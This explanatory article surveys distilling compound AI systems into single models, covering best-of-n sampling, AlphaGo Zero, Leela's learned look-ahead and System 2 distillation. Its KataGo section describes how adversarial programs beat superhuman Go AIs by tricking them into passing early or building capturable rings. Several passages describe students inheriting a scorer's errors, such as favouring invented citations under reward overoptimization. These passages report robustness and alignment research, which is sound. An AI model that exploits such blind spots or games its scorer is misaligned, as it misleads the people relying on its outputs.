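# Distilling compound AI systems into single models: what is kept, lost, changed or added

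## What it means to distill a system into a model

In machine learning, distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another model or a whole system, the teacher. The oldest use is compression, in which a company trains a large, expensive model and then trains a smaller one to match it. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) lists two other uses: combining several specialists in one model, and teaching a model behavior that at first required extra context. That context can include the output of a search procedure, a set of tools or a checker. When it does, distillation moves a system's work into a single model.

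A model is a large set of learned numbers, its weights, with a fixed procedure for turning an input into a prediction. A language model predicts the next token (a word or a fragment of one) and generates text by repeating this step. Training changes the weights, but ordinary use does not. A compound system joins one or more models to other parts and works as one unit. *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025), a survey, broadly defines it as any system that tackles AI tasks with several interacting components. *Design Methodology and Performance Trade-offs Management for Distributed and Compound AI Systems* (2026) is more specific, listing models, algorithms (which dispatch requests, judge outputs and combine results) and tools (such as databases, search indices and code execution). Explicit control logic decides which part handles a given input.

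The scaffold is everything in such a system except the model, including prompts, control code, tools, memory and retry rules. Many papers call it the "harness". *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses*, by Luo, Wang and colleagues, covers work up to August 2026 and uses "harness" more narrowly. It divides an agent, meaning a system that acts repeatedly in an environment to reach a goal, into a model, reusable artifacts (memories, written skills and programs) and a harness, which is the running logic that assembles context, calls tools and handles verification and recovery. For example, a checklist in a file is an artifact, while code that stops the model from continuing until it has completed the checklist is part of the harness.

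In one example, a coding agent has to make a project work with a new release of a library. It runs the tests and traces the failure to a function that the new release dropped. It swaps in the apparent replacement everywhere and passes the targeted test, but the full test suite shows that the change has broken something else. It undoes the patch, adds a small wrapper that preserves the old behavior, and passes every test. The record of such a run, with its reasoning, actions, tool calls and their results, is a trajectory. Much of this trajectory is useless for other projects, which have different files and failing functions. The habits that can transfer are reproducing the failure first, keeping edits local, running narrow tests before broad ones, and rolling back changes that break something.

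That way of working could be stored in the student's weights, in a written skill that the student retrieves, or in control code that forces the rollback. Someone who sees only the repaired project cannot tell which was used. Distilling a system into a model means storing the way of working in the weights, so that some or all of the scaffold can be removed.

### What the training signal can carry

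The simplest training signal is the system's final answers. Trainers collect them and adjust the student's weights until it gives similar ones. With access to a teacher model's internals, they can also use the probability the teacher gave to every possible next token, which shows how close the alternatives came. A closed commercial system exposes only text. Final answers reflect the system's quality, format and tone, and the effect of any selection made before the answer came out, but they don't show how the system produced them. Luo and colleagues point out that one answer may combine the model's own computation, a retrieved document and a checker that forced a revision, and nothing in the answer separates the three. A student can also pick up a teacher's style and confidence without its accuracy, a known failure that Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* cites from earlier research.

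A chain of thought, the text a model writes before its answer, shows the student some of how the teacher broke a problem down, and the student can learn to break down other problems in the same way. How much this helps depends on the text, which may be wrong or may not reflect what actually produced the answer. A strong teacher's reasoning can also be too hard for a small student to learn.

A full trajectory also contains the agent's actions and their results, so it can teach a student when to look something up, when to run a test and how to respond to an error message. Trainers who keep only the runs that succeeded cleanly lose the examples of recovering from a mistake, and in the repair example the broad patch and its rollback are the most instructive part.

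Trajectories also reflect the habits of the scaffold that produced them. *Learning What vs. Learning How* (2026) trained students to predict every token of the trajectories, including the scaffold's own messages, and found that training on a single scaffold's trajectories could make a student worse under other scaffolds than it was before. The problem is greater if the scaffold will be removed, because its trajectories may contain actions the student will no longer have. *Harness-Zero* (Ye, Lu and colleagues, 2026) addressed this by having a second agent review each step the student proposed under a plain scaffold with one command-line tool. The reviewer consulted guidance adapted from a much richer scaffold and, where necessary, rewrote the step using only the actions the student had. In a controlled comparison, students trained on the corrected trajectories succeeded on 30 percent of tasks,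 compared with 3 to 15 percent for other kinds of supervision, including trajectories recorded directly under the rich scaffold and trajectories from a stronger model.

Whatever recordings of a teacher contain, they cover only the situations a competent teacher gets into, and a student's mistakes lead to others. Song and Zheng give the classical bound, which is that if the student errs at a small rate ε in the teacher's situations, its total error over T steps can grow as εT² in the worst case, because one early mistake leads to states that no example covered.

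The remedy is to train on the student's own attempts. A reward gives one number per attempt, such as whether the final answer was right. A teacher model can give much denser feedback by computing how probable it would have made each token the student wrote. Thinking Machines compare learning from reward to playing chess without a coach, learning from recordings of the teacher to watching a grandmaster whose positions a novice rarely reaches, and per-token feedback to having an engine grade each of the novice's own moves. In one of their examples, a small model treats a trick question about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for the ice melting. The teacher's feedback penalizes the tokens that began the wrong line of reasoning, but not the wrong final answer, which was entirely predictable by then.

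Per-token feedback from a teacher can take much less compute than reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards. Thinking Machines quotes figures from the technical report on the Qwen3 models, in which a student that had learned from teacher text scored 55.0 percent on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6 percent with 17,920 hours of processor time, while per-token teacher feedback reached 74.4 percent with 1,800. The teacher need not be a bigger model. According to Hugging Face's *Distillation in 2026 (so far)* (2026), the coding company Cursor trained its Composer 2.5 model by putting a hint into the context and using the hinted model as teacher for the same model without the hint. This moved part of the scaffold, the prompt, into the weights.

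Feedback on a student's own attempts works mainly on behavior the student already produces. When training lowers the probability of a bad token, that probability shifts mostly to tokens that were already likely, so a better step that the student almost never takes gains little directly. Examples from a teacher can introduce such a step. The teacher's feedback may also be poor in the unusual situations that the student's errors create.

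### Best of eight, in one draw

Most of the issues in distilling a compound system arise even in a very small one. For example, a system can sample n answers to the same question from a language model, rate each with a scorer, and return the highest-rated answer. The scorer is usually another model trained on human preferences.

Choosing the best of n draws multiplies the model's original probability of giving an answer by n·uⁿ⁻¹, where u is the share of the model's ordinary answers that score no better. With a continuous score, an ordinary answer is equally likely to have any u from 0 (the worst) to 1 (the best). The best of n draws falls below a given u only if all n draws do, which happens with probability uⁿ, and differentiating this gives the factor. The same factor appears in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (2026). For n = 8, it is 8 at the very top, 1/16 at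 the median and practically zero at the bottom. Only one chosen answer in 256 comes from the worse half of the model's answers.

The usual measure of such a shift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average logarithm of the ratio of new to old probability, taken over outcomes drawn from the new distribution. Here the logarithm of that ratio is log n + (n−1)·log u. Over the chosen answers, log u averages −1/n, so the divergence is log n − (n−1)/n. For n = 8, this is 2.08 − 0.875, or 1.20 nats (the unit for natural logarithms).

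According to OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, the divergence is −log p when a system keeps drawing answers until one falls into a set that ordinary answers hit with probability p. A shift of 1.20 nats is therefore about as large as the shift from accepting only the best 30 percent of answers. An answer chosen as the best of eight outscores a fresh ordinary one eight times in nine.

The formula for the divergence assumes a continuous score. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected a widespread belief that the formula is always exact, showing that it is an upper bound. For example, if a model has only two possible answers, equally likely, the divergence can never exceed log 2, about 0.69 nats, however many draws the system makes. The formula is close to exact when the same answer rarely turns up twice, as with long free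 text.

Sampling eight answers takes eight times as much compute as sampling one, which is a reason to train a model to give best-of-eight answers with one sample. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) did this at Google DeepMind in *BOND*. Their method trains the student on the winning answers and also rewards the student's own attempts according to their rank among the original model's answers. On a summarization task with n = 8, this combination raised the rank of the student's answers more than training on the winners alone. They also found that the training can run in small steps. Taking the best of two answers from a model that already gives best-of-two answers amounts to best of four, and a third round makes it best of eight. Google used a version of the method for its Gemma 1.1 models.

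The trained student answers in one draw without the scorer, but it inherits the scorer's mistakes. If the scorer overrates answers that cite a source, whether or not the source exists, the system will select answers with invented citations too often. An engineer can fix this in the original system by replacing the scorer with a better one, but the student's preference for citations is in its weights and can only be changed with more training. The two also differ on questions unlike those in training, which researchers call out of distribution. The system still compares eight candidates on these questions, while the student relies on what it generalized from other questions.

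How much the scorer's errors matter depends on how strongly training optimizes its score. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a fixed "gold" scorer in place of human judges to study how pushing an imperfect copy's score too high can lower the true one. In OpenAI's summarization work, reinforcement learning could typically reach about 10 nats before true quality started to fall, and a plain best-of-n system would need about 60,000 draws per question to go that far. So 1.20 nats is mild optimization, and the computation needed for extra draws keeps most such systems in the mild range. Repeated distillation removes this limit, because sixteen perfect rounds of best-of-two would equal best of 65,536 while the finished student would still draw only once. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that their method is harder to exploit than ordinary reward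 training because it uses only the ranks of answers and mostly discourages bad ones. That may well help, but the ranks still come from the imperfect scorer.

### Four verdicts and three places

To tell what distillation did to a behavior, one has to compare the model before training, the whole system, and the student without the scaffold. Transfer is most in doubt for system-level behaviors, which appear only when the whole system runs. A behavior is kept if the student shows it alone, much as the system did. It is lost if it disappears when the scaffold is removed, and changed if it survives in another form, for instance less reliably or on fewer kinds of task. It is added if the student shows it although the system did not and nobody set out to teach it.

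In the best-of-eight case, the model keeps the higher-scoring answers, but the step that rejects bad draws is lost. The scorer's preferences change from a part that an engineer can replace into a tendency of the model. *Learning What vs. Learning How* describes an unwelcome added behavior, a drop in performance under unfamiliar scaffolds.

A single overall score is not enough to determine whether a distilled model has kept all of the original system's behavior. Ye and colleagues tested a model with 9 billion weights on spreadsheets, tool use across simulated applications, and chemistry problems. It succeeded on 23.3 percent of tasks with a plain scaffold and 41.7 percent with a rich one. The distilled student reached 44.3 percent with only the plain scaffold. But across 28 behavior patterns that the rich scaffold had brought out, the student recovered 82.3 percent on average, so some patterns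 had weakened or disappeared even though the overall score rose.

After distillation, a step such as checking one's work can end up in any of three places. It can be absorbed into a direct answer, with no written intermediate steps, so that wrong answers become rarer but there is no check to inspect. It can move into written reasoning, which makes the output longer but lets a reader follow the check. Or it can stay outside the model, as a test suite or proof checker that runs on every output. Mixtures are common. For example, a student like that of Ye and colleagues may learn to write a script that verifies its spreadsheet, in which case the model's weights determine when to check, but the computer still runs the check. Experimenters can distinguish these cases by removing the scaffold, then also forbidding written reasoning, and seeing at which point the behavior fails.

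Whether work that now takes a large scaffold regularly moves into a model's weights matters for forecasting. If it does, today's expensive systems are an early view of what single models will later do alone, including any undesirable behavior. If the work mostly stays in the scaffold, these systems show only what a builder with the same scaffold could achieve. Forecasts about Olympiad mathematics have depended on this difference.

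## Game search trained into a network

In 2017 DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by repeatedly training a neural network on the results of its own search. In Go, two players place stones on a grid and compete to surround territory. Games like this are useful for studying distillation because researchers can switch off the search, let the network choose moves alone, and measure how much strength the program loses.

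### The AlphaGo Zero loop

AlphaGo Zero's network takes a board position and outputs a probability for each possible move, called the prior, and a value between −1 (a certain loss) and 1 (a certain win). The scaffold around the network is Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Older programs judged a position by playing random games from it to the end, which gave the search its name. AlphaGo Zero uses the network's value instead.

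The search builds a tree of moves from the current position. For every move in the tree it stores the prior P, the number of visits N, and the average value Q of the positions it has reached through that move. In each simulation, the program starts at the current position and keeps following the move with the highest Q + U, where

U = c · P · √(visits to all moves from this position) / (1 + N)

and c is a constant that controls how much the program explores. When it arrives at a position that the tree does not yet contain, it runs the network there once. It then goes back along the path, adds one visit to each move and updates the averages.

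For example, suppose the search has made 400 visits from a position and c is 1. A move with a prior of 0.50, 99 visits and an average value of 0.10 scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20. Another move with a prior of 0.05, 4 visits and an average value of 0.30 scores 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. The next simulation follows this second move, although the network gave it a prior ten times lower. If its average stays high, it will end up with most of the visits.

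During training the program ran 1,600 simulations per move, which took about 0.4 seconds, and chose moves according to their share of the visits. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, note that these visit shares usually select much stronger moves than the network's priors. They therefore used the shares as the network's training target. The program began with random weights and played against itself, storing the visit shares π for each position and the winner z of the game (1 or −1). Training then adjusted the weights to reduce

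(z − v)² − Σ π · log p + a penalty on large weights

where v is the network's value and p its priors. The first term is the error in predicting the winner. The second is smallest when the priors equal the visit shares.

The improved network then goes back into the search. Because its priors are now closer to the moves that the previous search preferred, the same 1,600 simulations produce better moves, which become the next training target. A new network replaced the current best only if it won more than 55 percent of 400 games against it. After three days and 4.9 million games, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the earlier version that had defeated Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles. Silver and Hassabis (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero*, attribute the result to many small improvements, one per round.

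### The network without its search

DeepMind trained a larger network for 40 days and then entered it in a tournament both with and without search. The version without search, which played the move with the highest prior probability, reached an Elo rating of 3,055, compared with 5,185 for the version with search.

Every 400 points of Elo difference multiply the expected odds of winning by ten, so a player with a 200-point lead should win about three games in four. The bare network is rated 2,130 points below the full program, which means it could expect to score about one point in 211,000 games between them. Nobody played that many games, and the estimate extrapolates the Elo formula well beyond the range that matches can check. The formula was accurate at a smaller gap. AlphaGo Zero was rated 327 points above AlphaGo Master, an earlier program, which predicts 87 wins in 100 games, and AlphaGo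 Zero won 89.

Each program also had five seconds per move in the tournament, roughly twelve times as long as the searches that produced the training targets. Some of the gap therefore comes from a longer search than the one the network learned to copy.

Even so, the bare network was rated only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan, the program that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015 and ran its own search on 176 graphics processors. The network still chooses moves at a professional level, but without search it cannot spend more computation on a difficult position to find a better move, as the full program can.

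A network trained to copy its own search stays weaker than the search for several reasons. Silver and colleagues describe training as projecting the search's choices back into the functions the network can represent. Go has about 10^172 possible positions, so the network, like the best-of-eight student, has to generalize from the ones it was trained on. It also has to do its computation in a fixed number of layers, as language models do when they answer without writing any reasoning.

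A network that agrees with the search on 97% of moves will still choose a different move about three times in a game where it makes 100 moves, and one bad choice can be enough to lose. The training target doesn't separate harmless differences from ones that lose the game, because it records how often the search visited each move, not how much a different move would reduce the chance of winning.

More rounds of training may not close the gap between the network alone and the network with search either, because a better network also makes the search better. The gap would close only if the search stopped improving on the network's first choice.

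### A search tree written out in text

*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024), a later Google DeepMind paper, compares two ways of adding search to a language model. The model has 2.7 billion weights and was trained entirely on board games in text form. Given a chess position, it lists the legal moves with an estimated chance of winning for each, then names the best one. The estimates in its training data came from Stockfish, a leading chess engine. Playing this way, without any search, the model reached an Elo rating of 2,923.

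In the external version, a separate program ran Monte Carlo tree search and called the model at every new position. The model supplied the values and also predicted the board after each move, so the search did not need a chess engine. The rating rose to 2,988 with 100 simulations and 3,209 with 2,000. The higher rating is 286 points above that of the model without search, which corresponds to scoring about 84 percent against it. The ratings are approximate because the researchers calibrated them against Stockfish's results in fast games, and the searching versions were too slow to play at that speed.

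In the internal version, the model itself wrote out a search tree in a single call. This extended earlier work in which language models wrote out searches on simpler problems. The researchers built trees up to three moves deep, using Stockfish to evaluate the chess positions and expanding the top five moves at each point. They then cut the trees down to various depths and breadths and turned them into text. They trained the model further on a mixture of 40 percent search trees and 60 percent data like its original training data.

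The resulting model takes a requested depth and breadth in its prompt. It writes out the lines of play, estimates a value at the end of each, and passes the values back up using minimax, which assumes that both sides choose their best moves. In one example, it first ranked a move to d6 highest. After following its three best candidates one step further, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move.

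On 5,980 positions from existing games, the model produced a tree of the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time, though a tree with the right shape can still have wrong values. Playing strength rose with the size of the tree, up to the largest tested (four moves wide and two deep), which is better evidence that the search works.

The model learned a search procedure that the researchers designed, in which it writes out a tree of fixed shape. The training values came from an engine stronger than the model. The model was not trained on records of the external search, which grows its tree unevenly toward promising moves and relies on the model's own estimates. The experiment therefore shows that a model can learn to carry out a search on request, but it provides less evidence about whether a model can absorb a search that it already runs with a scaffold.

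Training the search into the network changed it. Like the external search, and unlike AlphaGo Zero's bare network, the model can use more computation to find a better move, but it does so by writing a longer text and uses a different algorithm. Because the search trees in its training examples did not include the quickest wins, the model sometimes moved its pieces aimlessly in winning positions. The researchers stopped such games once one side had a decisive advantage.

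### Look-ahead inside the network

A network that chooses a move in one pass might rely entirely on patterns in the current position, or it might work out some future moves internally. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, looked for signs of look-ahead in Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine built on AlphaGo Zero's approach. They studied the engine's network without its search. The network was trained on data from searches by an earlier Leela model.

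Leela's network has 15 layers and keeps a separate set of internal numbers for each of the 64 squares. The researchers picked about 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version did not. In one, White gives up a knight on g6, Black's only reply is to take it with a pawn, and a White rook then delivers checkmate on h4. If the network looks ahead, the numbers for h4 should affect its choice of the knight move.

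To test this, they made a copy of each puzzle with a small change, such as one piece added or removed, that made a different move best. They then ran the network on the original puzzle but replaced the numbers for a single square with those from the altered copy. In one of the middle layers, replacing them at the square of the player's second move (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. Among squares that play no special part in the puzzle, the most influential one in each position gave an average drop of only 0.55.

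They also found a place in the network that often carries information from the square of the player's second move back to the square of the first. Setting one number there to zero, out of about 1.5 million of its kind, cut the log odds of the right move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles. They then trained a simple probe to read the player's second move from the network's internal numbers. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

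These results come from difficult puzzles that the network solves, so they do not show that it looks ahead in every position. Jenner and colleagues also tested only a single line of play and could not say whether the network compares alternatives, as a search does. The follow-up study *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead. It also found evidence that the network considers several possible sequences of moves, and that its behavior depends heavily on the position.

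The training targets contained only how strongly the search favored each move, not the search tree. The network seems to have developed some look-ahead because it helps predict which moves a search will favor. This is another case of "changed", because an explicit search with visit counts became a shallower process that researchers can detect only with careful experiments.

A network can contain the right line and still not play it. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) worked out which move the same Leela network would choose if it stopped at each layer. In thousands of puzzles, the right move ranked first at a middle layer but no longer did at the last one. The signs of look-ahead were still present in these "forgotten" puzzles. About 87 percent of them involved a sacrifice, and in 68 percent the network finally preferred a quiet move.

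Sandmann and colleagues found that the self-play search favors the correct move in the forgotten puzzles, giving it an average of 93.1 percent of its visits. Such positions most likely never came up in training, so the network applied a preference for safe moves that works well in ordinary games. To test this explanation, the researchers shifted the network's internal numbers so that it gave less weight to the opponent's threats. The network then solved 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led it to solve 519 more but fail 129 that it had solved before.

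This excess caution counts as "added" because the network shows it where the search would not, and nobody set out to teach it. With the search restored and enough simulations, the full engine finds the forgotten solutions, but it needs more simulations than it would if it took its priors from the second-to-last layer. On puzzles that the network already solves, the last layer makes the search more efficient.

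### Blind spots that survive the search

Adding search back can correct the network's mistakes when looking a few moves further ahead reveals them. It helps much less when the network also misjudges the positions that the search reaches. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* with KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which uses a training loop like AlphaGo Zero's. They trained an attacking program solely to beat a frozen copy of KataGo, and let the attacker use KataGo's network to predict its replies.

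Their first attacker won 99.9 percent of games when KataGo played without search. It tricked the network into passing too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. A simple rule in the control code stopped the attack completely by forbidding KataGo to pass while passing could still affect the result. The rule made little difference to KataGo's strength in normal play.

The researchers then trained a new attacker against the protected program, and it exploited a deeper weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the ring. It loses to human amateurs, but it won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo playing without search. Against the unprotected version, it won 97.3 percent of games when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move, a level of search at which Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo is already much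 stronger than the best humans.

The search has trouble here because it relies on the same network to evaluate positions. For most of a losing game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 percent, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture. Simulations that stop short of the capture all return the same wrong value, so running thousands more of them does little to correct the estimate. A deeper search has a better chance of reaching the capture, which would explain why the attacker's win rate falls slowly as the search grows.

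In December 2022, KataGo's developer began starting a small share of the program's training games from positions typical of the attack, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues trained new attackers, which beat the improved networks with variations on the same ring. They also tested two other defenses. They alternated nine times between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, and they separately replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which evaluates a position by combining information from small neighborhoods of the board, with a transformer, the type of network that language models use. The table shows some of their results alongside the original ones and two from *Beyond the Board*, an account of the follow-up work by the research institute FAR.AI.

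| Program under attack | Positions searched per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | none | 100% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 1 million | 82% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, 2022 | 10 million | 72% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% | *Beyond the Board* |
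| KataGo, December 2023, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 27% | *Beyond the Board* |
| KataGo, May 2024, trained on ring positions | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| New program with a transformer network | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The rows involve different attackers, so they do not measure a steady trend, and the results at 1 million and 10 million positions come from only 50 games each. But search reduced the attacker's success in every direct comparison, and it helped most after defensive training. One new attacker won 81 percent of games against the program from the nine-round experiment when that program searched 512 positions per move, and only 4 percent when it searched 4,096. The undefended KataGo still lost most of its games when it searched 10 million positions per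 move, which takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

Since the transformer was vulnerable too, Tseng and colleagues think that self-play is a likely cause. A program that only plays an opponent with its own strength and habits may never explore certain kinds of position. The network learns from the search only about positions that come up in these games, and the search's targets there depend on the network's own values. If those values are wrong, the visit shares can be wrong as well, and the next network is trained on them. The full program therefore keeps the network's ring weakness, and further rounds of self-play did not remove it.

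People can use the weakness too. One member of Wang's team, a Go expert, learned the method from the attacker's games and won more than 90 percent of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) reported that Ke Jie, a former world number one who lost to AlphaGo in 2017, described the same kind of play in a live stream in August 2026. He said that deliberately messy, weak-looking moves now beat the best programs, even when the program starts with nine extra stones.

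Machines still have the advantage in ordinary play. In July 2026 the top-ranked human player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo two games to one (观察者网, *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI*, 2026), but he started each game with a two-stone head start and had five hours to think, while KataGo had to move within 20 seconds. Observers had still expected him to lose.

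## Multi-step prompting compiled into direct answers

A language model can write intermediate text, or answer several prompts in a row, before it gives a final answer, much as a game program searches before each move. This takes more computation but often gives better answers. *Distilling System 2 into System 1* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a model could learn to give the better answers directly. The terms come from psychology, where System 1 is fast, automatic thinking and System 2 is slow and deliberate. For example, people plan every turn when they first drive to a new workplace, but later drive the same route with little thought.

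The teacher and the student in these experiments were the same model, Llama-2-70B-chat, which Meta had released for anyone to download. The teacher used a multi-step prompting method, while the student answered directly. Researchers at Meta ran the method on a collection of questions without using any correct answers. On most tasks they ran it several times and kept the majority answer, dropping the question if there was none. On one task they changed the input in a way that should not matter and dropped the example if the verdict changed. They then trained the model on the remaining pairs of question and final answer, leaving out the intermediate text.

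### Four methods

In Rephrase and Respond, one prompt asks the model to restate the question in more detail, and a second asks it to answer the restated question. The researchers tried this on two small puzzles. One asks the model to join the last letters of some words, so that "Edgar Bob" gives "rb". The other describes a coin that starts heads up and several people who each flip it or leave it alone, and asks whether it is still heads up.

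System 2 Attention also uses two prompts. In the first, the model rewrites the input to remove opinions and irrelevant material, and in the second it answers from the rewritten version. Yu and colleagues tested it on trivia questions that contained biased information, such as a guess by the person asking.

Branch-Solve-Merge uses a model to judge two chatbot responses to the same request. The model lists criteria that suit the request, then scores the responses on each criterion in separate calls, and the control code averages the scores. Success is measured by how often the verdict agrees with that of human experts.

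The fourth method is ordinary chain of thought, in which the prompt tells the model to think step by step. The test was GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems.

The table gives Yu and colleagues' results in percent, except for the last two columns, which show the average number of tokens the system and the student generated per question.

| Task | Method | Model alone | System | Student | Tokens, system | Tokens, student |
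|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last letters | Rephrase and Respond | 30.0 | 44.5 | 98.0 | 42 | 26 |
| Coin flips | Rephrase and Respond | 56.1 | 77.2 | 75.7 | 112 | 50 |
| Trivia with biased input | System 2 Attention | 51.6 | 76.0 | 81.3 | 147 | 56 |
| Judging, Open Assistant data | Branch-Solve-Merge | 32.0 | 49.1 | 58.4 | 2,118 | 4 |
| Judging, MT-bench | Branch-Solve-Merge | 28.1 | 64.5 | 72.4 | 2,063 | 4 |
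| Grade-school math | Chain of thought | 7.6 | 52.8 | 7.1 | 270 | 18 |

The student outscored the system in four of the six rows, even though it learned only from the system's answers. This is partly because the system in the table answered each question once. When producing the training targets, it also voted among its own answers and dropped the cases where it was inconsistent, so the student learned from a better teacher than the one in the table.

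### Practice, filtering and transfer

Some of the student's gain could come from practicing the task. To check this, Yu and colleagues trained the model on its own direct answers to the last-letter questions, with the same filter but no rephrasing. Accuracy rose from 30.0 to 69.5 percent, so 39.5 of the 68 percentage points that the student gained did not require the multi-step method. Llama-2 could already solve the puzzle some of the time, and training on its more consistent answers made it do so more often.

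The remaining 28.5 points are better evidence of transfer. When the researchers trained the student on the system's answers without the filter, it reached 87.5 percent, so the rephrased answers helped on their own and the filter added about 10 points. The test had only 200 questions, but the differences are large enough that the small sample matters little.

The coin-flip puzzle gave a different result. Training on the model's own filtered answers left its accuracy at 54.5 percent, slightly below where it started, while training on the system's answers raised it to 75.7 percent. The whole gain therefore came from the system. Adding a hint such as "Flip means reverse" to the question raised the untrained model from 56.1 to 66.8 percent. Rephrasing probably helps in part by making clear that "flip" means turning the coin over, not tossing it. That meaning is the same in every question of this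 type, so the student could learn it once and store it in its weights. After training, its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt.

The puzzle students wrote about 26 tokens per question on last letters and 50 on coin flips, which leaves room for a line or two of working. They may have written out some of the procedure instead of learning to do all of it internally.

The judge answered in four tokens, so it had no such room. Models that compare two responses often favor whichever comes first or second, and Llama-2 alone gave inconsistent verdicts on 56.7 percent of the Open Assistant pairs when the order changed. Branch-Solve-Merge reduced this to 30.4 percent and the student to 12.2 percent. However, much of the student's consistency may come from how its training examples were selected, because the filter for this task ran the system on both orders and kept only the pairs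 where the same response won. Yu and colleagues did not report what happens if the model trains on its own direct verdicts after the same filter, so the filter's share of the gain is unknown, unlike on the last-letter task.

The student's judgment carried over to new data. It had trained only on requests from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations, but it agreed with human experts 72.4 percent of the time on MT-bench, which covers other kinds of request. GPT-4, a much stronger model, agreed 68.1 percent of the time when it answered directly and 73.8 percent when it reasoned first. The student still trailed GPT-4 on requests about reasoning, coding and extracting information.

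On the trivia questions, the distilled student avoided a loss of accuracy caused by the rewriting step. Rewriting helped when the input was biased, but on 50 questions without bias it lowered accuracy from 73.8 to 69.3 percent, perhaps because it sometimes dropped useful information. The student reached 78.6 percent on the same questions. The comparison is weak because there were so few questions, although the researchers averaged the results over three runs.

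### Why the arithmetic did not transfer

On the math problems, the student did no better than Llama-2 given eight example questions with their answers. Taking a vote among ten of the student's answers raised its score only to 7.4 percent, compared with 59.4 percent for a vote among ten chains of thought.

Noise in the training answers is unlikely to explain the complete failure. Only 56.8 percent of the answers were correct, and the filter removed just 12 of the 7,473 training questions. But the student trained on unfiltered last-letter answers reached 87.5 percent, even though the system that produced those answers was right on only 44.5 percent of the test questions.

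The procedures differ more. For the coin, the useful part of the first step is much the same for every question. For the judge, no criterion's score depends on another, so the criteria can be scored side by side and then averaged. In a word problem, later steps depend on earlier results. Suppose a baker makes 6 trays of 12 rolls, sells two thirds of them, and divides the rest among 4 shelves. The model needs the 72 rolls before it can work out that 24 remain, and the 24 before it can put 6 on each shelf. These numbers are new in each problem, and the final answer of 6 doesn't show how to get them.

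### The limit on steps in sequence

Like other transformers, Llama-2-70B computes each token by passing the text through a fixed stack of layers, 80 in this model. Each layer does many computations in parallel, but if the model answers directly, a computation in which each step needs the previous result has to fit into those 80 layers before the first token of the answer. Each time the model writes a token and reads it back, it can continue the computation through another 80 layers. A chain of thought of 270 tokens, the average on the math problems, therefore allows up to 270 × 80 = 21,600 layers in sequence.

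A language model passes little information from its last layer back to its first, because only the token it just wrote makes that trip. Llama-2 chooses each token from 32,000 possibilities, so a token carries at most 15 bits. At each layer, the model can also read the activations of earlier tokens, but only those from lower layers. *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* describes this design as forcing models to put their reasoning into readable language, where people can monitor it.

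Complexity theory makes the limit precise by comparing networks with circuits of simple gates. A transformer with a fixed number of layers that answers directly can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits can solve with a fixed depth, meaning the length of the longest chain of gates, and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The circuits may use majority gates, which output 1 when most of their inputs are 1.

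In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), Li, Liu and colleagues proved a tighter limit. If the network's internal numbers also have a fixed number of bits, a transformer that answers directly can solve only problems in AC⁰, a smaller class whose circuits have no majority gates. They also proved that written steps remove this limit, because for any circuit with T gates, there is a fixed-depth transformer that can carry it out by writing on the order of T tokens. The transformer writes down the value of one gate at a time, so it can look up each gate's inputs in the text. Circuits of this kind can do anything that an ordinary computer does in a reasonable time, so a long enough chain of thought can too.

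These theorems assume that questions can grow without limit while the number of layers stays fixed, so they have little bearing on short questions. In the coin puzzle, the coin is still heads up if the number of actual flips is even. This is the parity problem, the standard example of a problem outside AC⁰. But when the puzzle involves only a handful of people, a fixed network can store the answer to every possible case. The positive result is also limited, because it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

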